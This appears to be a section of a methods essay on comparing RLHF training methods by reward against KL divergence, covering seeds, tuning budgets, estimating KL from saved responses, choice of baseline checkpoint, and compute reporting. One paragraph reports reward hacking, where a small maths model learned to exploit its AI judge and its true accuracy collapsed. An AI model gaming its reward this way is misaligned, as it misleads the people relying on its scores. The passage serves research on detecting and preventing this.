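A single point per method is enough to rank two methods only when one has both higher reward and lower KL. Otherwise, readers need the whole curve. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* varies β for every method on three datasets and plots the resulting frontiers. It also marks its own method's peak reward with a horizontal line, so readers can compare peak rewards regardless of which model KL is measured from.

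*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) shows how to plot variation between runs, with a small marker for each of three seeds and a large one for their mean. The paper tests RGPO, the reinforcement learning method it introduces, on Anthropic's helpfulness data. RGPO had the highest reward and the lowest KL of the online methods in all three seeds, with a KL of about 0.36 against 0.43 for PPO. The paper includes DPO only as a reference point for KL because DPO has no online reward, although the same reward model could have scored DPO's responses after training.

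Three seeds are often too few to show that one method is better than another. Afrin and Shihab compared two ways of choosing training pairs for DPO, starting both from the same checkpoint in each of three seeds. The differences in score were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. All three favoured the same method, but the 95% confidence interval for the mean ran from −0.023 to 0.069. With three seeds, an exact test that flips the signs of the differences cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, and it takes six seeds to get below 0.05. Testing on thousands of prompts does not solve this, because it adds no independent training runs.

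Methods should also have equal tuning budgets, since a frontier keeps only the best points. Matrenok and colleagues note that SimPO, a preference method without a reference model, was tuned over four times as many settings as DPO in the paper that introduced it. The imbalance can also favour the older method, as when Brown and colleagues ran their new algorithm, KLQ, with default settings previously tuned for PPO.

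### Scoring saved responses

Measuring KL from several baselines does not require sampling again for each one. Researchers can sample responses from each final policy once, on a fixed set of held-out prompts, and save the exact tokens. The policy and each frozen baseline then score the saved responses. Scoring takes one forward pass per model, in which the model reads a whole response at once instead of generating it token by token. The estimate of KL from a given baseline is

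average of [log π(y|x) − log baseline(y|x)] over the saved responses.

Computing the average reward from the same responses guarantees that reward and KL describe the same distribution. Matrenok and colleagues use a similar shortcut in training. Their reference model never changes, so they compute its log-probabilities for the training responses once, in advance.

Scoring text takes much less time than generating it. In maths training on eight GH200 GPUs, Ackermann and colleagues found that generating responses took 7.4 seconds on average, about 120 times as long as a policy update, which took 60 milliseconds. Scoring the same responses with a frozen model of the same size should be faster still, because it needs only a forward pass, while an update also needs a backward pass. The ratio will differ with other models and hardware.

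Suppose a larger study compares two methods at five penalty strengths with three seeds each, which gives 30 final policies. With 2,048 responses per policy and 500 tokens per response, the study has about 31 million tokens to score. Scoring them under three baselines with 8 billion parameters each would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, at the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about an hour.

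This simple estimator requires saving only one log-probability per token from each model. The more precise estimator of Amini and colleagues needs full next-token distributions. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, saving these would take about 300 gigabytes per million tokens, so running the policy and the baseline side by side is easier.

Two cases need a different procedure. To estimate KL(π₀‖π), researchers sample from π₀ once and score those responses under every final policy. Best-of-n has no weights of its own for scoring responses, so researchers need Beirami and colleagues' estimator to get its KL from the model that supplied the responses.

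### A sample report for P and Q

The three-answer example is small enough to report in full. Suppose policies P and Q both started from the SFT model s, which was itself trained from the pretrained model b. Then s is the shared checkpoint and b is the second baseline.

| Item | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy and training reference | s | s |
| Reference resets | None | None |
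| KL from s, the shared checkpoint | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| KL from b, the second baseline | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Stage KL of SFT | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Stage KL of reinforcement learning | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Average reward | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gain over s | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| KL settings | KL(π‖baseline), nats per response, one prompt, temperature 1, exact sum | Same |
| Training seeds | 1 | 1 |

These figures show only that, at an average reward of 0.40, P is closer to the SFT model and Q is closer to the pretrained model. They do not show that P's training method is more efficient in general, because the ranking reverses when KL is measured from the pretrained model. With only one policy per method, readers also can't tell how the methods compare at other KLs or how much the result would vary between runs.

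A more specific claim could justify preferring one baseline over the other. If the developers want to keep what the model learned from SFT, s is the right baseline, and P has preserved that learning better than Q. If Q had skipped SFT and started from b, the shared checkpoint would be b, and the main comparison would favour Q.

The KLs here are exact because there are only three answers. Estimating them from 1,000 sampled responses per policy would give each KL from s a standard error of about 0.03 nats. The gap of 0.38 nats between P and Q would still be clear, but that precision applies only to these two policies and would not replace further training runs.

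### When no shared checkpoint is available

Two models built from different pretrained models have no shared checkpoint from which to measure KL. Sometimes a shared checkpoint exists, but its developer has not released it. Different tokenisers also rule out the usual token-by-token calculation. In these situations, researchers should not claim to compare methods at equal KL, and should instead compare gold reward, retained abilities and compute. Each developer can still report KL from its own checkpoints to describe its own training.

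Gold reward should come from something that none of the methods trained against. Afrin and Shihab recommend answers that a program can check, because even a separate AI judge may share errors with the judges used in training. Ackermann and colleagues showed the danger of relying on the training reward when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths, with another small model judging its answers. Without regularisation, the model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% as it learned to exploit the judge. A KL penalty brought accuracy to 55.5%, and their method of penalising large gradients brought it to 67.8%. These results can be ranked without a common KL baseline.

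NAAIMES advises evaluators to score all models' outputs with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and sampling settings can differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

To measure how well a model retains its abilities, researchers can run the same benchmarks before and after training and publish both scores. Final scores alone include differences that existed before training, while gains alone can favor a method that started from a weak model. The benchmarks also need to be hard enough that losing some ability would noticeably lower the score. Otherwise, a high score after training doesn't show that training did no harm.

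Compute matters more here because there is no KL budget to hold equal. NeurIPS asks authors to report the compute used by each run and by all the experiments together, and to say whether preliminary or failed runs required additional compute. For preference training, Afrin and Shihab also match the number of training pairs, generated tokens, judge calls and training steps. Without such limits, a method could win only because it used more resources.

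Developers of closed models can allow some KL comparisons without releasing their final policy. If they publish its responses and the log-probability of each token, outsiders can score the responses under any open checkpoint that uses the same tokeniser, though they would still have to trust the published log-probabilities. If the shared checkpoint is closed, the developer could let registered researchers submit responses for scoring. NeurIPS accepts limited access of this kind for closed models, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results.

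### Is this too much to ask?

Matrenok and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to repeat the training for each setup, so they repeated the evaluations three times instead. Their error bars therefore cover sampling noise but not variation between training runs. NeurIPS accepts cost as a reason for leaving out error bars if authors explain it.

Limited compute is a good reason to use fewer seeds, but not to leave out the baseline. Naming checkpoints and listing resets take almost no effort, and scoring saved responses under a second baseline takes little compute compared with training. Researchers with limited compute could repeat only the settings behind their main claim, especially where two curves are close. They can also add points to each curve without further training by sampling from saved checkpoints. Matrenok and colleagues, for example, saved five from every run.

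The other objection is that KL is a poor axis whatever the baseline. Gao and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt it as a measure of optimisation across very different algorithms, and naming a baseline does not answer them. Even KL from the policy whose responses trained the reward model is only an indirect guide to that model's accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues found that strong gradient regularisation could lead a policy to responses that the reward model scored more accurately than those it was trained on.

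When researchers can measure gold reward, reward-model error or lost abilities directly, those results should carry more weight than KL. A comparison of PPO with best-of-n can report both methods' KLs from the SFT model without treating equal KL as equal optimisation. KL is most useful alongside these tests, because it can reveal changes on prompts that no benchmark covers. A large KL on such prompts does not show that the model got worse, but researchers can use it to decide which prompts to examine.
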